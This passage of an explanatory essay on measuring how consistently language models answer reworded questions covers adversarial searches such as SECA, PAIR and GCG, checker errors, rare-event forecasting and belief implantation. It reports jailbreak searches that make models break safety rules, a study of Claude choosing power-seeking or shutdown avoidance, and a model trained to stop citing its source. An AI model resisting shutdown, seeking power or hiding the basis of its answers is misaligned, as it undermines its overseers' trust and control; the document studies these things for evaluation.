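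A searched rate also depends on which search the testers use. When Sharma and colleagues asked MiniMax-M2.1 about financial filings, PAIR succeeded on 12% of the answers that were initially faithful, and SECA on 51%. For GPT-5-chat on general topics, PAIR did better, with 24% against SECA's 10%. Each rate is a lower bound, so a tester who runs both searches can use the higher one. The samples are also small. The team reports 100 examples per dataset, but every accuracy figure for the closed models is a multiple of two percentage points, which is what 50 examples would produce.

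### Why no single multiplier works

The formula for Wₖ rules out using a fixed multiplier, such as three, to estimate what a search would find from the average rate, even when the tries are random. The worst-of-k rate is at most k times the average rate, because each try adds at most the average rate again. It also cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio of the worst-of-k rate to the average rate is at most 1 divided by the average rate. With five tries, the ratio can be as high as 5 for a model that fails 1% of the time, but no higher than 2.5 for a model that fails 40% of the time.

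A search may make hundreds of tries, so for common violations the second limit matters more. The study by Liang and colleagues shows the effect in two models. Its search raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate from 1.3% to 27.6%, a factor of 21 and a difference of 26 points. It raised Llama-3-3B's rate, averaged over subjects in the same way, from 47% to 81%, a factor of only 1.7 but a difference of 34 points. The search was therefore far more effective on GPT-4o-mini when measured by the ratio, but somewhat more effective on Llama-3-3B when measured by the difference. The factor of 21 is also imprecise, because 1.3% of 347 questions is only four or five.

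The difference in percentage points between the searched and average rates must be small when violations are very rare and the search budget is modest, and also when violations are so common that the average leaves little room for an increase. The increase in odds (the ratio of failures to successes) also varies between models, from about 29-fold for GPT-4o-mini to 5-fold for Llama-3-3B.

Two models with the same average rate can have very different multipliers, as Qwen2.5-3B (2.2) and DeepSeek-V3 (1.3) did. The multiplier depends on how the violations are spread across questions, which an average rate doesn't show. Finding out how far a search would exceed the average for a particular model therefore requires more than one try per question.

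Applying these figures to newer models is harder still. The most recent model in the table's studies is MiniMax-M2.1, released a few months after GPT-5. SECA succeeded on 40 to 57% of the model's initially faithful answers, depending on the dataset. None of these studies gives a searched rate for a leading model released in 2026. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between a model's size and how often the searches succeeded, and they left open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

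## Are the contradictions that a search finds real?

The inconsistency rates found by searching over rewordings are valid only if each counted rewording keeps the original question's meaning. In most of the studies, a language model judged this. Two human audits suggest that 11 to 32% of the rewordings such checkers accept change the meaning. The share is probably higher among accepted rewordings that also change a model's answer.

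### How checker errors build up

A rewording that changes a question's meaning is more likely to change the model's answer than a faithful one, so it is also more likely to score well in a search. If the checker misses the change in meaning, the search records a contradiction even though both answers may be right.

Suppose a checker accepts 1,000 rewordings, 950 valid and 50 invalid. If the model changes its answer on 1% of the valid ones, there are 9.5 real contradictions on average. If it changes its answer on 60% of the invalid ones, often correctly, there are also 30 spurious contradictions. About three quarters of the apparent contradictions are then spurious, even though 95% of the accepted rewordings are valid.

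In general, let e be the share of accepted rewordings that are invalid, r the rate at which valid rewordings change the answer, and s the rate at which invalid ones do. Then

spurious share = es / (es + (1 − e)r).

The next table keeps the same checker and varies only the consistency of the model.

| Valid rewordings that change the answer | Real contradictions | Spurious contradictions | Spurious share |
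|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 30 | 39% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 30 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 30 | 97% |

The more consistent the model, the less likely it is that a contradiction flagged by the search is real. Checker errors can also hide progress. From the table's first row to its last, real contradictions fall by a factor of 100, but the total a tester would count falls only from 125 to 31.

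This arithmetic applies to any test that counts changed answers, including a fixed sample. A search makes the problem worse because it tries many rewordings of each question, and a single checker error is enough to record a success. In the example, 3% of accepted rewordings produce a spurious contradiction. If these errors were independent, a perfectly consistent model would appear inconsistent on 14% of questions after five accepted rewordings each, and on 78% after fifty. Real errors probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword, which would lower both figures.

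SECA's checker receives only rewordings that have already raised the probability of the wrong answer, so changes in meaning are probably more common among them than among all the proposer's rewordings.

When Sharma and colleagues tested GCG, a search that replaces words, the final equivalence judge rejected between 60% and 100% of its apparent successes, depending on the model and on how similar the search had to keep the question. Rejections were rarer for PAIR, probably in part because an equivalence judge had already guided that search. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seems to have been the judge both during the PAIR search and in the final test. If so, the final test could not catch mistakes that the judge had made during the search.

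### What the human audits found

Liang and colleagues asked two people with degree-level training in science or engineering to judge pairs of questions, and compared their judgments with those of SECA's checker. The checker's precision, the share of its accepted pairs that the annotator also accepted, was 0.77 for one annotator and 0.68 for the other. Its recall, the share of the annotator's accepted pairs that the checker also accepted, was 1.00 for both.

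The paper does not report the number of pairs or how the team chose them, but the published figures fit 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. One annotator rejected 7 of those 31 and the other rejected 10. Both agreed with the checker on all 21 pairs it rejected. The checker's only errors were therefore accepting rewordings it should have rejected. In a search, this is worse than rejecting good rewordings, because a wrongly accepted rewording can produce a false contradiction, while a wrong rejection only wastes an attempt.

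With only 31 accepted pairs, the true precision could plausibly be from 60 to 89% by the first annotator's standard and from 50 to 81% by the second's. The audit also included rejected pairs, so it was not a sample of SECA's successes alone. SECA's published equivalence error of 0.00 is not independent evidence that the rewordings kept their meaning, because the checker that filtered them also produced that score.

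These errors could matter a lot for the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini failed on 27.6% of questions when given the searched wordings. If the audited pairs are typical, 23 to 32% of those wordings changed the question's meaning. In the worst case, these invalid wordings could account for nearly all of the failures. If they were no more common among the failures than among the other questions, the confirmed failure rate would be about 19 to 21%.

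That estimate may be too low, because a rewording can shift a question's meaning without changing which option is correct. The checker saw the answer options and the correct answer, and its instructions allowed a rewording to use information from the options. In the maize example, dropping the word "wild" changes the question slightly, but the same option may still be the only correct one. If so, a model that picks another option has made a real mistake, even though the two questions are not strictly equivalent.

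Sharma's team ran a larger audit, in which two annotators judged 150 randomly chosen examples. The team reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. SECA's first annotator agreed with the checker on 86.5% of pairs, and chance alone would have produced 49%, so kappa is about 0.73.

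In the audit by Sharma and colleagues, two annotators and the model judge each decided whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. The judge's agreement with each annotator (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64) was about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.63). Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the difficulty of the task, which a better checker could not remove.

The judge's precision on equivalence was 0.82 measured against the first annotator and 0.89 against the second. A counted failure also requires an unfaithful answer, and the judge's precision on that was 0.75 and 0.87. If the two kinds of error are independent, the first annotator would agree with the judge on both points for about 61% of counted failures, and the second for about 78%.

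Those percentages could be too high for successful attacks alone. The published figures imply that the annotators considered only 50 to 60% of the rewordings equivalent and 25 to 29% of the answers unfaithful, so the sample must have included many failed attacks. Camburu and colleagues examined successful attacks, but they checked whether the sentences were realistic, not whether the contradictions were real.

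Several of the printed examples from Sharma and colleagues would probably not survive a careful reading:

- "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became a question about which companies compete with it and belong to the same industry. The excerpt from the filing lists kinds of competitor, such as venture debt funds, and names no companies. Qwen3-4B replied that it could not answer, which may be correct for the new question.
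- A question about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake became one about the "leading theory". The document says which fault experts suspected first and then describes two conflicting later conclusions, so the new question has no clear answer.
- A question about the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils became one about how to classify an organism that spreads by contact.

The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how common such shifts are.

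### When the model declines to answer

Many of the failures in that study were abstentions, in which the tested model refused, hedged or said it had too little information. A language model labeled the failures by type and could give one failure several labels. The table shows how often it applied the abstention label.

| Search | Models | Share of failures labelled as abstention |
|---|---|---|
| SECA, using probabilities | Open | 56.4% |
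| AutoDAN | Open | 45.5% |
| PAIR | Open | 44.3% |
| GCG | Open | 39.6% |
| Added tokens | Open | 33.2% |
| PAIR | Closed | 23.4% |
| SECA, using text alone | Closed | 22.7% |

Part of this follows from the design of the searches, because GCG, AutoDAN and the version of SECA that used probabilities all looked for wordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. But PAIR had no such target, and its share on the open models was almost as high as AutoDAN's.

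Whether an abstention contradicts an earlier answer depends on what the model says when it abstains. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read a passage about farmers who had driven away the local hawks, and answered that disease among their chickens would decrease. After a rewording that seems faithful, it said that it could not answer from the passages. That claim conflicts with its earlier answer, which it had drawn from the passages. At least one of the two replies must be wrong, so the pair meets the definition of a violation, although the model made no conflicting claims about the chickens themselves.

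If a model names a capital city and later replies only "I don't know", both replies could be true. The change is still evidence against a stable belief, because anyone who attributed that belief to the model would have predicted the same answer again. It isn't evidence of an opposite belief. A refusal on safety grounds is even weaker evidence against a stable belief, since a model can refuse a question that it would otherwise answer consistently.

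Testers should therefore report abstentions separately from conflicts between two definite answers. If abstentions were spread evenly across the three datasets, excluding them would lower SECA's average success rates on the open models from 32%, 23% and 49% to about 14%, 10% and 21%. The multiple-choice results of Liang and colleagues don't have this problem, because a success required the model to choose a wrong option.

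### Answers that vary when the question stays the same

A search tries many wordings, which also makes it easier to mistake random variation for an effect of wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording. A program that tries 50 wordings once each has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and it may record the wording used in that attempt as damaging.

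To rule this out, testers can ask the model both the original question and the wording the search found several more times. Fluri and colleagues used repeated questions as a control for their forecasting checks, and SECA's tests gave both wordings up to 30 tries. But counting any error in 30 tries can hide a real difference between the wordings. On mathematics questions, Llama-3-8B made at least one error on 73% of the original questions and 70% of the searched wordings, but on a single try the error rates were 8% and 30%.

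Switching off the randomness, as Sharma's team did, removes most of this problem but creates a smaller one. A model that gives one answer a 51% probability and another 49% will always output the first. If a rewording reverses the two numbers, the output changes even though each probability has moved by only two points. Testers who can see the probabilities should report them with the change of answer.

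### Answers that change under pressure

When a test questions a model over several turns, the conversation itself may give the model a reason to change its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 subjects. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, and followed that answer with up to eight challenges. The data contain 36,951 turns.

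The challenges came from eight templates. Some only express doubt ("Are you sure?") or insult the model. Others cite disagreement from an expert or from most people. Two suggest a specific wrong answer, one by pretending the model has already given it.

The researchers analysed the results with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Let h(t) be the chance that a model abandons its answer in round t if it has kept it until then. The chance that it still has the answer after round t is

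S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Of 140 test conversations, 88 (63%) included a wrong answer within eight rounds, and in those 88 the first wrong answer came at round 5.7 on average. A constant risk of about 12% per round would also produce 63% failures, but the average among those failures would be about round 3.9. So the risk must have risen as the conversation went on. It is unclear how well the 63% represents all nine models, because the paper does not explain how the 140 conversations relate to the fifth that the team set aside for testing, which should be more than 800.

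The risk was higher when a challenge differed sharply in content from the one before it. Li and colleagues also found that a large total change over the conversation seemed to protect the model. That second result may be at least partly an artefact, because total change accumulates with each round, so longer conversations have more of it, and one of the statistical models used totals for whole conversations.

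These failures are real weaknesses, but most do not violate a consistency check on rewordings, which requires the two questions to mean the same thing. An expert's objection adds new information to the question. People often change their minds when an expert disagrees with them, and nobody would call that a contradiction. "Are you sure?" gives no evidence about the answer, so switching to a wrong answer after that challenge alone is harder to justify. Li and colleagues do not give failure rates for each kind of challenge, so readers cannot tell how many of the 88 failures followed a challenge that contained no evidence.

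Rewording a single question can also add new claims to it. In their instructions for PAIR, Sharma and colleagues suggested adding ambiguity and "subtle contextual hints". Their equivalence judge allowed new information if it was important to the question and did not contradict it. Some of PAIR's successes may therefore show how a model responds to a hint, which is closer to the pressure experiment than to a test of wording.

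### How to confirm a find

The most reliable remedy is for people to read the contradictions that the search reports. In the worked example, that is about 40 pairs. Among 100 randomly chosen accepted rewordings, only about five would be invalid, which would make the checker look 95% reliable even though only a quarter of the contradictions were real. SECA produced about 96 successes for GPT-4o-mini, so each reader would need a little over three hours at two minutes per pair. Specialist questions need specialist readers, and each pair needs at least two readers because agreement between annotators is low. Readers should also see some pairs on which the model's answer did not change, without knowing which are which, so that a surprising answer does not affect how they judge the wording.

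A second automated checker costs less. If it catches 80% of the invalid rewordings that the first one missed and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones, the example's 30 spurious contradictions fall to 6 and its 9.5 real ones to about 8.6, so the spurious share drops from 76% to 41%. If both checkers tend to miss the same invalid rewordings, and the second catches only 30% of those the first missed, the share is still 71%. The search program must also not use the second checker, or it will start to select invalid rewordings that both checkers accept.

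Repeating the questions requires only more calls to the tested model. Trying both wordings 20 times for each of 96 finds would take 3,840 calls, while the search scores up to 270 rewordings for every question. This control tests whether the wording affects the answer, but not whether the wording is valid.

Testers could also show the model both questions and both of its answers, and ask whether the answers conflict. If the model's reply explains how the questions differ, a person should recheck the rewording. If the reply confirms that the questions mean the same and withdraws one answer, the conflict was probably real, and the testers learn which answer the model keeps when shown both. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues report such a test.

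The results would need careful interpretation, because asking a model to reconsider can itself change its answers. A model might withdraw a good answer because the request implies that something is wrong, or invent a difference between two equivalent questions to justify answering them differently. Testers could reduce these risks by asking the model whether the questions mean the same thing before showing it any answers. They could also include pairs with no conflict, to see how often the model reports a conflict anyway.

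## What does it show when a search finds few contradictions or none?

A test may find no contradictions because the model has none or because the test missed them. If a random sample contains none, testers can still calculate an upper limit on the average rate of contradictions. Before they can set any limit based on a search that finds none, they have to show that the search finds contradictions when they exist.

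### No violations in a random sample

If violations occur at a rate q, the chance that n independent draws contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 draws without a violation, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the average rate is below 0.3%.

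The bound applies only to questions from the same source as the sample, and only if the draws are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers. But if a few fragile questions cause nearly all the violations, those answers are little more informative than 100 independent draws, and the bound is closer to 3%.

Finding no contradictions in a random sample puts no limit on the worst-case rate. A model that changes its answer on one in 1,000 rewordings of every question has an average rate of 0.1% and a worst-case rate of 100%, yet a sample of 1,000 rewordings would contain no contradictions 37% of the time. If the answers changed on one rewording in a billion, the worst-case rate would still be 100%, and even a sample of a million would almost certainly contain no contradictions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*,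 point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

### No violations from a search

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search, because its tries are not random draws. Most of the 270 rewordings a program tries may be small variations of one unpromising sentence. Rewordings count as a sample only if the program generates them before the model's answers start to guide it. SECA generates nine of these per question.

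When Sharma and colleagues searched for failures in Qwen3-4B on general topics, GCG and AutoDAN found none, while PAIR and SECA found failures on 18% and 20% of its initially faithful answers. Because a search can miss failures, the share of answers for which it finds none is an upper bound on how faithful the model is. The team describes its results as a lower bound, which would be true only if the searches found the worst rewordings.

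Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced the same ambiguity in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, when they searched for prompts that make a chatbot produce toxic text. Their best search, ARCA, succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but at most 8% against Vicuna, which had been trained to avoid such text. The lower rate could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that ARCA was too weak.

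The researchers tested two searches, ARCA and GBDA, on puzzles known to have solutions. To build the puzzles, they tried up to a million short texts in front of each prompt and noted the rare outputs that resulted. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it will probably close the bracket instead. Each search then had to find any preceding text that produced the same rare output. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. When ARCA could change ten times as many tokens, it still solved only 30.6%.

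ARCA's failures against Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. The researchers suspected that a better search would succeed. Another team published GCG the same year, and Sharma and colleagues describe it as highly effective at getting models to break their safety rules.

### Planting contradictions

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues had already developed a similar test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). For each image, they replaced only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered as much as the rules allowed. The modified network gives these two groups different labels, so some allowed alteration certainly changes the label, and a competent search should find one.

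The team applied the test to the searches that researchers had used to evaluate 13 published defences against altered images. In 11 cases the search failed the test, and stronger searches broke all 11 defences. The team also tried about as many random alterations as the search had used. If random alterations often succeed, the planted weakness is too easy to find and the test proves little.

None of the consistency studies described so far plants contradictions in this way, but testers could do so by fine-tuning a copy of the model to answer wrongly when a question has some unusual but harmless feature, such as putting the condition last. They would check by hand that valid rewordings with this feature exist, then run the search on the copy without giving the search any information about the feature.

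The result would give a bound like 3/n, but for the worst case. If the search has an independent probability r of finding a violation on each vulnerable question, it misses all N of them with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The table shows the largest N for which that probability is at least 5%.

| Share of planted contradictions the search finds | Vulnerable questions that could remain after a clean search |
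|---|---|
| 11% | 25 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

If a search as weak as ARCA found nothing on 100 questions, a quarter of them could still have a rewording that changes the answer. This calculation assumes that the model's own contradictions are as easy to find as the planted ones. Testers cannot verify this directly, so they should plant several kinds of contradiction and base the calculation on the search's lowest success rate among them.

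### Comparing searches and budgets

The overlap between two searches can also indicate how much they miss. Suppose one search finds violations on 20 questions and another on 30, with 15 questions in common. The second search found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all vulnerable questions, there are about 40 in total. The two searches together found 35, so about five were missed. With only three questions in common, the same calculation gives a total of 200 vulnerable questions.

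Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and *STADS* (2018) applied related methods from ecology to software testing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases, which is likely when both use a language model to write the rewordings. If both searches find nothing, their agreement is uninformative, so testers would need to compare them on another model, or on an earlier version, where they do find violations. Sharma and colleagues ran several searches on the same datasets, but their main results give only the success rates, not the overlap.

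A third method is to plot the number of finds against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has clearly missed some. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Consider a model that flips on half of all rewordings for 10% of questions, and on one in 10,000 for the rest. By the worst-of-k formula, random tries would give these rates:

| Tries per question | Questions with a violation |
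|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | 66.9% |

A tester who stopped at 100 tries would see an almost flat curve and might conclude that about 11% of questions are vulnerable, when all of them are.

Adaptive searches make such curves even less reliable. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) defines the risk that remains after software testing as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. Standard estimates assume that the chance of finding a given bug stays the same, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) shows that this chance rises when a testing program learns from earlier inputs. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable may have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. A search for contradictions can likewise fail many times before it reaches a kind of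 wording that produces them.

The consistency studies report only a few points on such curves. Yu and colleagues report results for one and five rewordings, and Cao and colleagues for two, five and eleven wordings.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of violations leaves out how close the model came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that closeness to predict what will happen over many more queries than it tests. The paper studies harmful instructions and misaligned choices, not contradictions.

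The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to that query shows the behaviour. A query that produces only refusals in a few tries may still have a p of 0.1%. The researchers measure p for each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

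log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) converts the score back to a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.6:

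| Queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵, or 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁰⁸, or 8.3% |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 queries once would probably find no contradictions, but the trend would still show that much riskier queries are likely to appear at larger scale.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries and the chance that the harmful sentence would appear at least once across up to 500,000, then compared the forecasts with the results. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered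 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer).

The paper reports the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the next table converts them into factors. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error of the baseline |
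|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability of the keyword | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of the harmful sentence at least once | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The second row matters most after a clean test, because it covers cases so rare that testers would expect to see fewer than one. A six-fold error is large for most purposes but small compared with the range of possibilities that remains when a test finds nothing. The error in forecasts of the highest probability fell from about 105-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so the method tends to overstate the risk.

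The team also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using whole replies instead of fixed sentences and sampling each query at least 100 times. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

### What a forecast of contradictions would need

The multiple-choice experiment is close to a consistency test, because the question stays the same while the surrounding text changes. For rewordings, p would be the probability that the model's answer to the reworded question conflicts with its usual answer to the original. For linked questions, p would be the probability that two sampled answers break the rule linking them. If a model says yes to a question 99% of the time and yes to its opposite 2% of the time, the answers conflict with probability 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 3%.

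Testers would have to read the model's probabilities or sample many replies. If they switched randomness off and saw only the text of the reply, p would always be 0 or 1, with no values in between to extrapolate from. They would also need a separate fit for each original question, because in a pooled set one fragile question could supply all ten of the highest scores. With 1,000 rewordings of each of 100 questions, that means 100,000 prompts, or ten million replies if each prompt needs 100 samples.

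Invalid rewordings are especially likely to distort this forecast, because they tend to score highest and the forecast depends entirely on the ten highest-scoring rewordings of each question. People could check those ten for each question (1,000 pairs in this example) and replace any invalid ones with the next highest.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closest to such a forecast, although it concerns harmful replies. It uses 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, estimates the risk from 30% of the 7,725 prompts and predicts the worst case among the rest. The split is random, so almost every request has rewordings in both parts. The experiment therefore doesn't test forecasts for new requests, only for new wordings of familiar ones.

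Even a good forecast would apply only to more questions from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test a changed source or an adversary who adapts to the model's replies, and either could make the method fail. A forecast for 100,000 random rewordings does not cover a search such as SECA, which can build on one successful wording after another until it reaches one that random rewording might produce once in a trillion tries.

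The source of the test inputs matters even when no adversary chooses them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often random strings of tokens make models write excessively long or repetitive replies. The estimates varied substantially depending on which of several smaller models was used to define which strings were likely. The paper presents its figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as rates to expect in real use. Similarly, testers who forecast contradictions from rewordings written by GPT-4o mini would need a new estimate for questions typed by users.

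The method also cannot show that a question has no damaging rewording. The fitted line always slopes the same way, so the forecast probability approaches 100% as the number of rewordings grows, whatever the data. Even a forecast that a violation is likely only after a billion rewordings still implies that one will eventually appear.

### Estimating very rare violations

A search can produce an estimate of the average rate if it keeps track of how much it favours each question. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing question x from the ordinary source, and Q(x) the probability that the search draws it. Then

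average rate = the mean of v(x) × P(x) / Q(x) over questions drawn from Q,

where v(x) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation that the search is 1,000 times more likely to draw than the ordinary source counts as a thousandth of a violation. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the chance that random text would make a language model output a particular word or word fragment. They used models with one, two and four layers, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, usually too few for random sampling to produce even one example. They obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

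Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often the output would occur under it. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that produces the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes are effectively random. A failed search for such an input would therefore be no evidence that the output is impossible.

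Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later confirmed that search-based estimates can fail when the search finds nothing, and report that for the rarest outputs these estimates often fall to exactly zero. They propose searching through the model's internal values instead of its input text. This method often beat activation extrapolation when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tends to overestimate.

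Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can vary. Failures were heavily concentrated in certain versions of a problem. On one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. The method learns to sample failure-prone versions more often, and it needed up to 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling for the same precision. But it can learn only from observed failures, and the team had to exclude some combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

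To use importance sampling for rewordings, testers would need P and Q for each rewording. SECA does not provide them, but a trained generator like that of Yu and colleagues could. P would be the probability that the generator would produce the rewording before training, under neutral instructions, and Q would be the probability after training. If P and Q differ too much, a few rewordings with very large weights would dominate the estimate.

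### Training against a known search

Developers can add the contradictions that a search finds to a model's training data. If the same search then finds none, the model may have become more consistent in general, or only on the kinds of wording that this search produces.

For example, a developer might at first consider these two explanations equally likely. If the old search would find no contradictions 95% of the time under either explanation, finding none leaves the probability of each at 50%. A new search might find none 80% of the time if the improvement is general, but only 10% of the time if it is narrow. Finding none with the new search would then raise the probability of a general improvement from 50% to 89%.

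Experience with other kinds of adversarial training favours the narrow explanation. Wu and Hilton note that robustness to one search method generally transfers only weakly to others. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes defences for image classifiers that looked much less robust once researchers adapted their searches to each defence. The evidence on consistency is mixed. Yu's fine-tuned model also improved on rewordings written by another model, but the self-correcting forecaster of Paleka and colleagues did not reliably improve on rules that its corrections left out.

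Training can also invalidate an earlier measurement of a search's strength. A search that recovered 90% of planted contradictions before training might recover far fewer afterwards, because the model may now resist the search's style of wording specifically. Testers should therefore plant contradictions in the trained model and measure again.

The second test is also more informative the more it differs from the first. Asking the trained model the old questions again shows only whether it learned those examples. Running the same search again is a harder test because the program can react to the model's new answers, but it still uses the same kinds of rewording. A model that has learned only narrowly is even less likely to pass a search with a different source of candidates and a different scoring rule. However, if developers use that search to choose between trained versions of the model,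 they are selecting for models that pass it, so they will need another search for the final test.

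## Which figure should inform a claim about what a model believes?

Suppose a model names the same capital city for 97 of 100 randomly chosen wordings of a question, and a search then finds a natural wording that makes it name a different one. Some people would say the model believes its usual answer and occasionally slips. Others would say that if the model really believed that answer, it would also have given it for the new wording. They disagree about what a belief is, a question philosophers have long debated.

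### The case for the average rate

Under the working definition in the opening section, a system counts as having a belief if crediting it with that belief helps to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a similar view. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants milk and be surprised to find none. She can lack a few of these tendencies and still believe it. If she has only about half of them, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it.

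On both accounts, the average rate is roughly the right measure because it shows how regularly the expected behaviour appears in ordinary conditions. Rare exceptions do little to undermine a claim of belief. A wine glass is fragile even though it would survive a fall in bubble wrap. Similarly, a model might believe a fact even though an unlucky wording produces a different answer.

People contradict themselves too, and we still say they have beliefs. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of respondents chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. A second group had the same choice, but the certain option was described as 400 people dying, and only 22% took it. If the groups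 were alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording. We still say the respondents had beliefs about what happens to the other 400 people when 200 out of 600 are saved.

The parallel is imperfect because the experiment concerned choices rather than facts. We also don't know how people would fare against an automated search. A tester cannot ask a person 270 rewordings of one question without the person remembering earlier ones, whereas a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last. People may look stable partly because nobody can test them as thoroughly.

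A more serious objection is that a high average can come from something shallower than belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One of them was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team compared three methods:

- They stated the fact in a persuasive system prompt.
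- They edited the parts of the network associated with the true fact.
- They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that assumed the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The team then set tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and document-trained models usually relied on the fact, except when it was blatantly false. The edited model did poorly. A tester who stopped there would have credited the first two models with the same belief.

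The researchers told the prompted and document-trained models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained model usually kept it and sometimes argued back. Unlike rewordings, these challenges add reasons for doubt, but they show that two models can behave alike in ordinary use and differ greatly in how well the fact holds up when challenged.

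A high average is also weaker evidence if developers trained the model to achieve it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the tag as its source. On facts absent from the training data, the share of responses that met this standard rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model was still easier to talk out of a fact than one trained on documents about that fact alone. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the share on several tests. But the researchers warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop naming its source.

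### The case for the searched rate

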